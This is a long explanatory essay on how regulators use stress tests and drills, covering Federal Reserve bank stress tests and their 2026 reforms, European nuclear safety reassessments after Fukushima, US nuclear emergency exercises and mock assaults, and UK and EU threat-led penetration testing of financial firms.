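| Actual CET1 ratio | Most the bank may pay out, as a share of recent profits |
|---|---|
| Above 7.7% | No limit |
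| Above 6.9%, up to 7.7% | 60% |
| Above 6.1%, up to 6.9% | 40% |
| Above 5.3%, up to 6.1% | 20% |
| 5.3% or less | Nothing |

Regulators adopted this rule because some banks kept paying dividends and bonuses in 2007–09 while their finances deteriorated, using up money that could have absorbed losses.

As of December 2026 the formula still stands, but the Fed has decided to average the projected fall over two tests from 2028.

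### What the tests changed

According to the Fed's 2025 proposal, the tested firms' common equity ratios have more than doubled since 2009, and their common equity has grown by over $1 trillion. The tests don't explain all of this growth, because regulators also raised ordinary capital requirements after the crisis and investors had become more cautious.

Critics often object that banks meet higher requirements by lending less. *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks did reduce lending, particularly to riskier borrowers. This is either a drawback of the tests or their purpose, depending on which borrowers the banks turned away. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés and colleagues, 2020) found that the most affected banks moved credit from riskier areas to safer ones and charged more for small loans. Total credit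 did not fall, because smaller banks took over some of the business. This is reassuring for the borrowers, but some of the risk may have moved to banks that the Fed tests less often or not at all.

The published results also gave investors new information. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, studied share prices around the 2009 announcement. They found that investors had largely worked out which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much, and that the shares of banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls did worse. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, found unusual price movements and heavier trading after later disclosures too.

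Each test may tell investors less than the one before, though. Glasserman and Tangirala (2016), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the 2013 and 2014 tests and found that the projected losses of banks that took both were almost perfectly correlated, so investors could have predicted most of the second set of results from the first.

The pandemic caused the first recession after the tests became annual. The large banks began 2020 with a combined CET1 ratio of about 12% and ended it with about 13%, and they kept lending. That is a good result, but government payments to households and firms prevented many defaults. The Fed also stopped share buybacks and capped dividends in the second half of the year, which suggests that it did not want to depend on the buffers alone.

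### The failure the tests would have missed

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. Ten weeks earlier, its parent company had a CET1 ratio of about 12%, similar to that of the bank in the example. Silicon Valley Bank had invested a large part of its deposits in long-term Treasury and mortgage bonds while interest rates were very low. When the Fed raised rates in 2022, the bonds lost value.

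Accounting rules allow a bank to record bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature. Silicon Valley Bank had about $15 billion of losses on such bonds, nearly as much as its entire equity, but these losses did not reduce its capital ratio. More than 90% of its deposits exceeded the limit for federal insurance. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank could not raise cash fast enough to meet further withdrawals.

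The bank had grown quickly and was not due to take its first Fed stress test until 2024. An earlier test might not have helped much. The Fed's severe scenarios in the preceding years had paired recession with low or falling interest rates, which would have made the bank's bonds look like a strength. The test also does not assess the risk that depositors will leave, because it measures whether losses would use up a bank's capital.

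In 2024 the Fed ran a separate exploratory analysis in which deposits suddenly became more expensive, including in a recession with high inflation and rising rates. It published only combined results and did not use them to set requirements. The main scenario still assumes falling rates, with the ten-year Treasury yield dropping by 1.8 percentage points in the 2026 version.

The Levy Economics Institute argues that this leaves the results biased. High interest rates increase the income that the models project, but the regulatory capital ratio captures only some of the losses they cause on existing bonds. The scenario also excludes a recession in which inflation keeps rates high, as might follow an energy shock. The criticism of the scenario seems right to me. The criticism about bond losses applies less to the very largest banks, whose capital already reflects price changes in bonds they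 hold as available for sale.

The large banks that underwent stress tests came through 2023 well, and some gained deposits from customers who had fled smaller banks. This may be because they had more capital, because customers expected the government to rescue a very large bank, or both.

### Should regulators rely on imagined crises?

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the 2008 crisis, requires banks and regulators to imagine future disasters and change what they do now as a result. For example, banks undergo stress tests and write "living wills", which are plans for their own orderly closure. *Regulation by Hypothetical* (Baradaran, 2014), published nine years before Silicon Valley Bank failed, questions this reliance on the foresight of regulators and bankers, because they had failed badly at foreseeing trouble before 2008.

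The usual reply is that capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, as it did in the pandemic. This holds for an unforeseen event if the capital ratio records the losses. The experience of 2023 shows that capital helps much less if the ratio omits them, or if depositors withdraw their money before anyone has finished calculating them.

*A Theory for Deliberation-Oriented Stress Testing Regulation* (Weber, 2014), by the law professor Robert Weber, argues that stress tests are valuable mainly as a way to make directors and managers discuss dangers that their everyday risk models treat as too rare to matter. On this view, a precise loss figure matters less than a boardroom debate about what could cause the loss.

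If Weber is right, the US system has moved in the wrong direction. A bank learns little about its own weaknesses from a figure that the Fed calculates with the Fed's models. The part of the old system closest to Weber's idea was the review of how banks planned. Citigroup's plan failed that review in 2014, but the Fed later phased out rejections on those grounds. It had respectable reasons. Banks complained that they could not tell what standard they had to meet, and it is hard for a supervisor to distinguish a serious discussion from well-written minutes. The ECB's 2026 reverse stress test is closer to what Weber wanted, because each bank had to work out for itself what could cause the loss.

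*Stress Testing the Banking Agencies* (Turk, 2020) makes a third proposal, that regulators use stress tests to find out how well their own rules would work in a crisis. In 2021, for example, regulators could have tested what would happen to official capital ratios if interest rates rose by four percentage points. The test might have shown that a bank like Silicon Valley Bank could lose most of its equity while its ratio hardly moved, which would have been a finding about the rule as much as about any one bank. But as Van Loo pointed out, an agency is reluctant to run a test that might embarrass it.

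### The 2026 results and the worry that every bank passes

In the results the Federal Reserve (2026) published in June, 32 banks together lost nearly $708 billion and all stayed above the minimum ratios. Their combined CET1 ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 in 2025 and 2.8 in 2024. The comparison is rough because only 22 banks took the 2025 test.

Compared with 2025, the scenario had steeper falls in share prices (58% instead of 50%) and commercial property prices (39% instead of 30%), but a smaller fall in economic output (4.6% instead of 7.8%). Loan losses rose, but capital held up, mainly because the models projected more interest income, partly from recent loan growth and partly from the scenario's higher interest rates.

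When every bank passes a stress test, that alone is weak evidence that the test is too easy. *Stress testing the stress tests* (Vigna, 2026) concludes that such a test may not be stressful enough, but banks know the test is coming and hold enough capital to pass, which is what the regulator wants them to do. A high failure rate would not prove that the test was working well either.

Since 2020, a worse test result has been supposed to raise a bank's capital requirement through the buffer. The buffers in force in June 2026 range from 2.5% to 11.5%, the highest being that of Deutsche Bank's US business, so the test does affect some banks. But 12 of the 31 banks whose buffers come from a test are at the 2.5% floor, including three of the four largest US banks (JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo). For these 12, the test currently adds nothing to the requirement they would face anyway.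 A bank whose formula gives 1.5%, for example, could do a percentage point worse without having to hold more capital.

The 2026 results did not change any bank's capital requirement, because in February the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the buffers until 2027 so that it could first revise its models in response to public comments. Some regional banks take the test only every other year, so the buffers of Fifth Third and KeyCorp are still based on 2024 results. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, arguing that the Fed should use the new results because they reflected the banks' current risks.

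### The dispute over the Fed's models

The freeze came out of a long dispute over secrecy. Banks see the scenario in advance, but for years the Fed only partly described the models it uses to estimate their losses. In December 2024 the Fed said it would open the models to public comment. Trade groups for large banks sued the same month, demanding more transparency and a say in the rules.

The banks have a reasonable legal point, because the test result is a binding requirement and agencies normally have to publish binding rules in draft and answer objections. Outsiders may also find mistakes in a model that its builders missed.

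The argument for keeping models secret is the same as for scenarios, that a bank can game what it knows in advance. If a model applies one loss rate to all loans of a certain type, a bank that knows this can swap safer loans of that type for riskier ones that pay more interest. Its projected income rises while its projected losses stay the same, so it looks stronger in the test even though it has become weaker. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned that gaming and less conservative models would produce an "ossified exercise" and "illusory comfort".

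Some evidence supports Barr on the direction of the changes. According to *DFAST model changes would boost capital ratios*, an article on the news site Risk.net, the Fed calculated that its proposed models would have raised banks' ratios under stress by an average of 0.29 percentage points in the previous two years. That doesn't prove the new models are too lenient, since the old ones may have been too harsh. Barr's prediction of stagnation has partly come true, because public consultation has already left one year's results unused. That may not happen again if later consultations take less time.

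Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has led the push to change the stress tests. Her stated goal is to keep them rigorous "while also improving transparency and reducing unnecessary volatility" (InvestmentNews, *Fed supervisory shift toward transparency could steady markets and credit outlook*). In a speech on stress testing at Mansion House on 18 September 2026, she highlighted two additions to the reforms that had come from public comments (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*). The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

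The Fed will now invite comments on its scenarios every year and on any major change to its models. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (Bao Yilong, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that banks with large trading operations will face two sudden market shocks each year instead of one, and the Fed will count the larger loss. This makes it harder for a bank to arrange its trades around a single shock.

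The averaging rule starts in 2028, so that both tests in the average use models that the public has commented on. In an example from the 2025 proposal, which the final rules largely follow, a bank's ratio falls by 3.5 percentage points in one test and 5.5 in the next, so the formula uses 4.5. The formula does not average the dividend part, because banks choose their own dividends. Adding dividends of 1.5% gives a buffer of 6.0%, compared with 7.0% under the original rule.

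Averaging works well on temporary swings. If a bank with no dividends has projected falls of 3, 3, 5, 3 and 3 points in five successive tests, its buffer rises by two points and then falls by two under the original rule, a total movement of four. With averaging, the buffer is 3, 3, 4, 4 and 3 (assuming the test before the first was also 3), a total movement of two. If the bank really has become riskier and the results are 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5, the buffer moves by two points in total under either rule, but averaging delays the full increase by a year.

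That probably helps explain why the Fed, using data from 2019 to 2024, estimated in its 2025 proposal that averaging would reduce volatility by only about 17% across all the banks. Averaging over three years would have reduced it by roughly 40%, but the Fed rejected this because the older results would be out of date. Bao reports an expected reduction of about 50% for the final reforms as a whole.

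The Fed expects the proposal to have no material effect on overall capital requirements, but the amount of capital banks actually hold could still fall. Banks hold more than required, partly because they can't predict next year's buffer. The proposal says that steadier requirements might encourage them to hold less extra capital and lend more. This would be a benefit in good years, but would leave banks with less capital to absorb losses in a crisis.

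Barr, who cast the only vote against the reforms, had suggested separating the tests from capital requirements instead, according to the American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*. Bao reports a similar argument from Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets. Appel says the Fed should stop using an increasingly hollow exercise to set capital and use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and press for corrections. The Fed could then change the scenario or the model without a year of consultation, because no bank's capital requirement would depend on the test.

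European supervisors already work somewhat more like this. They use the EU-wide test to set guidance on how much extra capital a bank should hold. This guidance is an expectation, not a legal minimum. They can also run one-off exercises on a particular danger, such as the 2026 test on geopolitical risk. The ECB still treats the subject as unsettled, with a speech on 23 October 2026 entitled *Stress testing in a changing risk environment*. But separating the test from the requirement makes it easier for a bank to ignore a bad result. Supervisors would themselves have to insist on repairs, and keep insisting after several years without trouble.

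## Safety reassessments and graded drills at nuclear plants

A nuclear plant has no all-purpose protection comparable to a bank's capital, because a sea wall does not help in an earthquake and a generator does not work under water. A regulator therefore has to decide which events each plant must withstand, and check those choices without waiting for an accident. European regulators do this largely by reassessing the plants, while American regulators rely more on routine inspection and graded exercises.

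### The design basis

Before a company can run a reactor, it must show that the plant would survive a specified set of events, called its design basis, without a serious release of radiation. The set includes equipment failures, such as a burst cooling pipe, and natural events, such as an earthquake of a given strength. Engineers turn each event into numbers, such as the height of water that a door must hold back. They calculate cautiously, usually assuming that a backup system also fails. The choice of events also determines which equipment must meet the strictest quality standards, according to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026.

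Accidents worse than those a plant is designed to withstand are called "beyond design basis". They are possible, but regulators have judged them too unlikely to design for in full. Regulators sometimes revise that judgment with experience. The NRC, for example, added rules for station blackout, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power, and for reactors that fail to shut down when they should. Operators can meet these rules with less specialised equipment and less cautious calculations than the design basis requires.

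A plant can meet its design basis perfectly and still be dangerous, if the design basis is wrong.

### What happened at Fukushima

When a huge earthquake struck off Japan on 11 March 2011, the running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down as designed. The earthquake cut the outside power supply, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high reached the plant. TEPCO, the plant's operator, had prepared for one of about six metres. The water flooded generators, switchgear and batteries in low-lying rooms. Without power, the staff could not keep the fuel cool, and three reactor cores melted.

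In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi could exceed 15 metres, but the company asked for more research instead of building defences. A scheduled reassessment with a deadline for repairs might have made that delay harder.

The plant's backup generators were also nearly all vulnerable to flooding. TEPCO had several so that the plant could cope if one failed, but a single flood disabled almost all of them. One air-cooled generator on higher ground kept working and saved reactors 5 and 6.

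The emergency response had similar gaps. Officials were supposed to manage the crisis from a centre about five kilometres from the plant. The earthquake damaged the centre's power supply and communications, and the building had no filters to keep out radioactive dust. Officials abandoned it after four days.

### The European stress tests

Two weeks after the tsunami, European heads of government asked for a safety assessment of the EU's roughly 140 reactors. By 24 May the European Commission and the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) had agreed on the questions, according to a timeline in Modern Power Systems.

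| Subject | What each operator had to work out |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | The strength the plant was designed for, and how much more it could take before the fuel was at risk |
| Flooding | The same for water levels, and which equipment would fail first |
| Loss of power and cooling | How long the plant would last if outside power, generators and batteries failed in turn, or if it lost the river or sea water that carries away its heat |
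| Severe accidents | What staff could still do to contain radiation once fuel had begun to melt, in the reactor or in the pools that hold used fuel |

Operators had to assume that each layer of protection failed in turn, however unlikely that was. This made the exercise similar to a reverse stress test of a bank. It also looked for what World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight* calls "cliff-edge" factors, the points beyond which a serious accident becomes unavoidable. Suppose a plant's switchgear stands seven metres above sea level. A 6.9-metre flood does little harm, but a 7.1-metre flood cuts power to every pump. An operator that knows this can raise the switchgear or seal the room without first working out how likely a seven-metre flood is.

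The assessment had three steps, which EUbusiness sets out:

1. Operators assessed their own plants and proposed improvements, by 31 October 2011.
2. National regulators reviewed the operators' work, added their own requirements and reported by 31 December.
3. From January to April 2012, experts from other countries reviewed the national reports. More than 80 took part, according to ASN's *Approval of the report on the results of stress tests*, a note from the French nuclear regulator.

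The peer reviewers questioned each regulator and visited plants, but did not redo the operators' calculations. Their main contribution was to compare practices between countries, since a reviewer from abroad is more likely to question a practice the national regulator has accepted for thirty years.

### What the tests found, and what followed

The tests covered all 15 EU countries with nuclear plants, plus Switzerland and Ukraine. No regulator concluded that a plant had to close for technical reasons, but almost every plant needed improvements. In October 2012 the Commission announced that, of 145 reactors, 54 did not meet current standards for calculating earthquake risk and 62 did not meet those for flooding. At 81 reactors, operators did not keep their severe-accident equipment in a place protected from widespread destruction. The Commission also found that 32 reactors had no filtered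 vents, which let staff relieve pressure inside the containment building while trapping much of the radioactive material. It estimated that upgrades across the EU would cost €10 billion to €25 billion.

*Final Stress Test Report Highlights Four Main Areas For Improvement* (Dalton, 2012) reports that ENSREG recommended common guidance on natural hazards, a review of each plant at least every ten years, better protection of containment buildings, and measures such as mobile pumps and hardened control centres to limit accidents caused by natural disasters.

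The tests had no pass mark, and neither ENSREG nor the Commission could order repairs. According to NS Energy, experts made follow-up visits to eight power stations, and each country wrote an action plan for its peers to review in April 2013. But the Commission's communication on the tests, which EU Monitor reproduces, left it to member states to check that operators did the work. *EU stress tests*, a joint statement by ENSREG and the European Commission, conceded that full implementation would be a long process.

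Safety upgrades at French nuclear plants have taken years longer than first required. The nuclear safety authority, ASN, required each plant to have a "hardened safety core", a small set of equipment meant to keep working in conditions far beyond the design basis. This included an extra, protected diesel generator for every reactor by the end of 2018. The operator, EDF, could not meet that deadline, and ASN extended it to the end of 2020. EDF is spreading some of the larger works over reviews that run into the 2030s. The programme is still among the most ambitious in Europe, and operators can reasonably argue that rushing construction inside a working plant is also dangerous.

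The United States chose a cheaper approach. The NRC ordered operators to keep portable pumps and generators and to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards. In 2019 it made the equipment requirement permanent, but the commissioners voted three to two to drop a provision that would have required all operators to protect the equipment against the recalculated hazards. The majority preferred to deal with those hazards plant by plant.

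Critics thought the European tests too narrow. Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objected that operators had left out some unlikely accidents and that some had not reassessed their sites by modern methods. The Commission's figures on earthquakes and floods support the second complaint. Austria, which has no nuclear power, abstained when the other countries endorsed the final report. A separate group studied attacks on plants, but the public report omitted its conclusions, as Nuclear Engineering International noted. Keeping weak points in plant security secret is defensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone fixed them.

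### Periodic safety reviews

The stress tests were a one-off emergency exercise, but the EU then made part of the method permanent. A 2014 directive requires a safety review of every plant at least once every ten years. The operator compares the whole plant with current knowledge and standards, including any new evidence about floods or earthquakes, and the regulator decides what the operator must improve to keep the plant running. The directive also requires countries to review one another's work on a chosen subject every six years. The subjects were ageing equipment in 2017 and fire protection in 2023.

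The United States has no equivalent ten-year review. The NRC argues that its inspectors watch plants continuously and that it can impose new requirements when it learns something new. It also reviews ageing when an operator renews a licence, which so far can be for up to 20 years at a time. When the NRC set that limit in 1991, it wanted "a useful opportunity to validate and reassess" what it knew about ageing. In July 2026 it proposed doubling the limit to 40 years, arguing that operators have managed ageing well. Some plants could then apply to run for a total of 100 or 120 years. In July 2025 the NRC extended its approvals of standard reactor designs from 15 years to 40. With both changes, the NRC would have fewer fixed dates on which to reopen a decision, so it would rely more on the original approval and on routine inspection.

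### Graded exercises in the United States

American emergency exercises date largely from 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. State and federal officials gave conflicting advice, and more than 100,000 people left the area. The NRC then required tested emergency plans for every plant and the towns around it.

Each plant holds an evaluated exercise every two years. Control-room staff, usually working in a simulator, see the signs of a developing accident. They have 15 minutes to classify it on a four-step scale and 15 more to notify state and local authorities. They also recommend whether people should shelter or evacuate. State and county officials decide what to do, and show that they could sound the alert, direct traffic and check evacuees for contamination. At least once every eight years, each state also practises keeping contaminated food and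 water from the public.

The NRC evaluates the plant operator, and FEMA evaluates the public authorities off site. NRC staff usually take part in four of the full-scale exercises each year, according to the NRC's *Exercise Schedules*. FEMA reports its preliminary findings in public. In spring 2026, for example, it evaluated Pennsylvania and Maryland and scheduled a public meeting for 1 May, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*.

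Unusually, NRC inspectors grade operators mainly on whether they notice and correct their own mistakes. If staff perform a task badly but the operator's critique properly identifies the weakness, the NRC does not treat the weakness as an inspection finding, though inspectors make sure they can check the correction at later exercises. If the critique misses the weakness, the operator has broken a rule. This gives operators a more direct reason to be candid than bank stress tests or airport exercises do.

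Since 2000, the NRC has tracked how often plant staff classify an emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective measures correctly and on time. A plant that scores below 90% over two years drops out of the best category and faces extra inspection. For example, a plant that gets 44 out of 50 right scores 88% and falls below the threshold.

### From a deficiency to the licence

FEMA reserves its most serious grade, traditionally called a deficiency, for failures that cast doubt on whether the authorities could protect the public. A county that could not alert its residents might receive one. The authorities normally have 120 days to correct the deficiency and show that the correction works, often in a repeat drill. They can leave a lesser fault until the next biennial exercise.

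Barnes (2024) explains in *Alert and Notification* that FEMA has no power over the reactor, but the NRC relies on FEMA's assessment of local plans when deciding whether a plant can receive or keep a licence. If the NRC finds that a plant's emergency preparations no longer give reasonable assurance of protecting the public, and the faults remain after four months, it must decide whether to shut the reactor down or take some other action.

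A regulator can threaten to close a nuclear plant over poor emergency planning, but the threat is hard to carry out. In May 1983 the NRC threatened to close Indian Point, north of New York City, because of gaps in local emergency plans. In June it let the plant keep running, after New York State offered to fill in for an unwilling county. Closing a large power station punishes its owner and customers for faults that may belong to a county government, so a regulator usually looks for a way to avoid it.

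A local authority can exploit this dependence. In 1983 Suffolk County on Long Island concluded that a safe evacuation of the area was impossible and refused to take part in planning for the new Shoreham plant. The owner wrote a plan that relied on its own employees, and the NRC eventually accepted it, but by then the company had agreed to close the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion. Opponents of Shoreham regarded the county's refusal as honest local judgement, while supporters saw it as a veto on nuclear power disguised as emergency planning.

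### How much the exercises prove

Everyone involved knows the date of a graded exercise long in advance. For many years they could also guess the scenario, because evaluators wanted to see every function in one day, which required an accident that grew steadily worse until it released radiation. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, critics pointed out that a terrorist attack would not follow this pattern. The NRC changed its rules in 2011 to require varied scenarios, including an armed attack, a very fast accident and one with little or no release. This reasonably addresses the complaint about predictable scenarios but does less about rehearsed performance, and the NRC's inspection procedure still has an attachment on how to judge cases in which someone prompts the participants.

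James Lee Witt, a former head of FEMA, reviewed the emergency plans for Indian Point in 2003. He concluded that the exercises were of limited use in exposing faults because the system tested compliance with rules more than the ability to protect people. Operators can reply that the graded exercise is only a small part of their preparation, since control-room crews practise responding to accidents in a simulator many times a year.

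Severe accidents are too rare for accident counts to show whether reassessments and drills make nuclear plants safer. If each of about 95 American reactors had a one in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year, the country could expect roughly one a century. It would take longer than a regulator's career for the accident record to distinguish a regime that halved this risk from one that had no effect. Exercises also start with an accident already under way, so they could improve only the response.

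Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the strain of the 2011 disaster, including evacuation and long displacement. Most of the dead were elderly, and dozens of patients from one hospital and its nursing home died during or soon after a chaotic evacuation. Both sides of the present American debate can cite these deaths, either as evidence that evacuation can kill and should be ordered less often, or as evidence of the danger of moving frail people without having practised.

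### Mock assaults

The NRC also tests nuclear plants' armed guards. It has staged a mock attack on every operating plant every three years under a programme that Congress mandated after the 2001 attacks. A trained team tries to reach and disable vital equipment, and the guards try to stop it. If the guards perform ineffectively, the NRC records a deficiency and grades its significance. The law also requires the NRC to report the results and any corrective action to Congress each year.

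*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the commissioners decided on 3 April 2026 to end NRC-led mock attacks by 2028. Operators will then run the exercises, and the NRC will observe one. NRC staff had recommended a smaller change: the agency would keep two exercises, and operators could help write the scenarios. Even that change would have cut inspection time from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*.

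The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that the public will lose an independent test. The objection is strong, because an operator that hires the attackers and plans the attack has an incentive to choose an attack that its guards can defeat. Van Loo's case for outside testers applies here. In *Reactor Security Inspection*, the NRC defends the revised inspections by pointing out that its inspectors based at each plant will still watch daily security. But those inspectors can't learn how the guards would fight from seeing whether a gate is locked.

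### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

Emergency planning was already becoming more flexible. In 2023 the NRC let developers of small and unconventional reactors either follow the detailed rules for large plants or set measurable goals for their emergency response and show in drills and exercises that they met them. *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (Federal Register, 2023) also allows the planning zone around the plant to shrink to suit the danger. This is reasonable because a small reactor holds less radioactive fuel, and many designs would release it more slowly.

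In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules, with a deadline of 23 November 2026. The agency's July 2026 proposal would offer the flexible approach to every reactor, including large ones, whose operators had shown no clear interest in it when the 2023 rule was written. For most reactors, the zone in which officials plan for immediate evacuation or shelter now has a radius of about ten miles. Under the proposal the radius would generally be between two and ten miles, and a two-mile zone would cover one twenty-fifth of the area of a ten-mile one. Reactors that produce less than 300 megawatts of heat, roughly a tenth of the output of a large plant, could have a zone that ends at the site fence.

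Where a reactor's emergency planning zone ends at the site fence, the NRC does not require FEMA to make findings on the plans of surrounding towns. Counties could still hold exercises with FEMA's help, but the reactor's licence would no longer depend on how well they did. This would largely prevent a repeat of Shoreham, where state and county officials held up the licence by refusing to take part in emergency planning, but it would also largely remove the main source of pressure on local authorities to prepare.

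Operators of existing plants could apply for a smaller zone only after state, local and tribal authorities had agreed. The proposal would also remove the requirement that people outside the emergency programme review it. The NRC considers this requirement redundant because its own inspectors check the programme.

The NRC argues that decades of research have shown the ten-mile zone to be too cautious, and that an automatic evacuation can do more harm than the radiation. It adds that international guidance recommends a zone of about two to three miles for urgent action at large reactors, and that emergency teams could extend their response beyond the zone if necessary. The last claim is the weakest, because evacuating a hospital six miles from a reactor is much easier if its staff have a plan and have practised it.

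The proposal would also change the design basis for future reactors by sorting accidents according to the likely frequency of the event that starts them. Existing plants could adopt the new definitions voluntarily. Some events that no specific rule covers might then drop out of the analysis as not credible. This would spare designers from studying absurd accidents, and the NRC would keep its special rules on station blackout. But experts had misjudged how often a tsunami like the one at Fukushima was likely to occur, and a threshold is only as reliable as the frequency estimates behind it. A further proposal in September would grade earthquake requirements by risk and change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants, according to Hale (2026) in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*.

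On 22 October 2026 the agency completed a rule on the use of test data from government demonstration reactors, its first major reactor rule under the order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The rule did not change the emergency-planning duties.

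## Simulated attacks and outages in finance, and their extension to AI

Because the capital that absorbs a bank's losses can't restart a payment system after a cyberattack, financial regulators use two other kinds of test. In a threat-led penetration test, specialists attack a firm's live computer systems with its permission, using the methods of real attackers. In an operational stress test, firms assume that an attack or outage has already stopped an important service and work out how to restore it. In 2026 the Bank of England began preparing to add advanced AI to both kinds of test.

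### How an authorised attack works

Britain's scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014. The Bank of England, which runs it with the country's other financial regulators, wants it to help firms find, understand and repair weaknesses in their defences. A test takes many months and goes roughly like this:

1. The firm and its supervisor choose the services whose loss would do the most damage, such as large payments, and list the systems behind them. They set the attackers a target, such as reaching the system that releases payments. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test.
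2. A specialist company studies who might want to attack the firm, how such groups have worked in the past, and what a stranger could learn about the firm from outside. It turns this intelligence into a few attack scenarios.
3. Testers act out the scenarios on the live systems for several weeks, under rules that limit what they may touch. The control group can halt the attack if it endangers real services.
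4. The control group tells the defenders about the test. Attackers and defenders compare their records, look for the points at which someone could have noticed or stopped the intrusion, and may replay parts of it together.
5. The firm writes a repair plan with causes, deadlines and the names of the people responsible, and supervisors follow its progress.

The defenders don't know about the test, so they can't rehearse for it, whereas the staff of a nuclear plant can rehearse for an exercise with a published date. A bank may discover that its alarms worked but nobody was reading them.

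Testers can't fully imitate criminals, who can spend a year on one bank and don't mind damaging its systems. Testers have only a few months and must keep the bank running. To make up for this, the control group may give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's login, so that they can still test the inner defences. If they then reach the payment system, this doesn't show that an outsider could have got in.

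### Who takes the test and who sees the results

The ECB and the EU's national central banks published a similar method, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Each country could decide whether to adopt it and whether to require firms to take part. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, requires the firms that authorities select to undergo such tests. TIBER-EU is still used as a manual for carrying them out, and the ECB revised it in 2025 to match DORA.

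| | CBEST (UK) | TIBER-EU, before DORA | DORA (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the test | Firms and market infrastructure important to the whole financial system | Important firms in countries that adopted the method, often as volunteers | Firms that authorities select for their importance, risk and technical maturity |
| How often | Supervisors decide | National authorities decided | At least every three years, unless the authority sets another interval |
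| Who sees a firm's results | The firm and its supervisors | The firm and the authorities overseeing the test | The firm and its authorities, which certify that it carried out the test properly |

All three rely heavily on outsiders. DORA lets some firms use their own staff as testers, but they must hire external testers for every third test. Banks that the ECB supervises directly must always use external testers, and the intelligence must always come from an outside company. This partly fulfils Van Loo's proposal that outsiders should help design and run such tests. The firm still hires and pays the testers, though, so a supervisor has to make sure the target is worthwhile.

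Before 2023, the UK authorities shared CBEST results only with the firms that took part, according to the law firm Linklaters. They now publish a yearly summary of common weaknesses without naming firms. The summary adds no requirements, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow points out.

This secrecy hides banks' weak points, as it does those of nuclear plants, but it also prevents customers and investors from knowing which banks did badly. According to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, it is hard to tell whether British or American banks are better defended, partly because individual British results are secret and partly because US regulators have no equivalent test. A US financial stability council has endorsed tabletop exercises, but these don't necessarily involve breaking into live systems.

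Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the tests make banks safer. Rowe, in *Bank of England on cyber defences*, reports on an annual summary in which the Bank found gaps in some of the most basic defences and warned that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place. For example, if a bank updates the server that the testers broke into but keeps the procedure that left it out of date, the next attacker will find another outdated server. Banks may still be improving even though basic faults recur, because different firms take the test each year and skilled testers will look for whatever weakness remains.

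### Assuming that the attack has succeeded

An operational stress test covers many firms at once, which matters because banks depend on one another and on shared infrastructure. It does not assess whether attackers could get in.

The UK standard for these tests is a time limit, which the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) calls an impact tolerance. The committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, expects firms to complete payments by the end of the day they are due.

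Restarting a system is only part of meeting the limit. Suppose a bank normally makes 1 million payments a day and can process at most 1.2 million. After a two-day outage, 2 million payments are waiting. The bank can clear 200,000 of them a day on top of its normal work, so it needs ten days to catch up. If it works through the queue in order, every new payment in the first five days will be late too. The bank can still send the few thousand payments on which other banks and markets depend on time if it can pick them out of the queue.

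Breeden and Mackinnon (2023), in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, describe a simulated attack on everyday payments. An attacker, helped by an insider, altered payee details at two firms at once to redirect customers' money, and the firms confirmed the attack outside business hours. The test was a desktop exercise with no pass mark. The Bank concluded that the industry needed better ways to make joint decisions at night and at weekends. It also urged firms to prepare public messages in advance and to make sure they could quickly offer stranded customers emergency cash or larger overdrafts.

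The 2022 test also affected the Bank's own rule. It supported the view that rushing to pay by the end of the day, when nobody knows which payment details are genuine, could do more harm than paying late. The FPC changed its impact tolerance to allow for such cases, and for cases in which a firm can't recover until a supplier does. Turk similarly proposed that banking agencies use stress tests to find faults in their own rules.

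### The 2024 test of settlement

The Bank's next test dealt with wholesale markets, where financial firms trade with one another. The scenario was an attack that corrupted data in settlement, the step at which a buyer's money and a seller's securities change hands. Participants worked through versions with a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer attack. They included large and specialist banks, and representatives of insurers and building societies played the customers of the disrupted services. All had volunteered, and they supplied data and explained in workshops what they would do.

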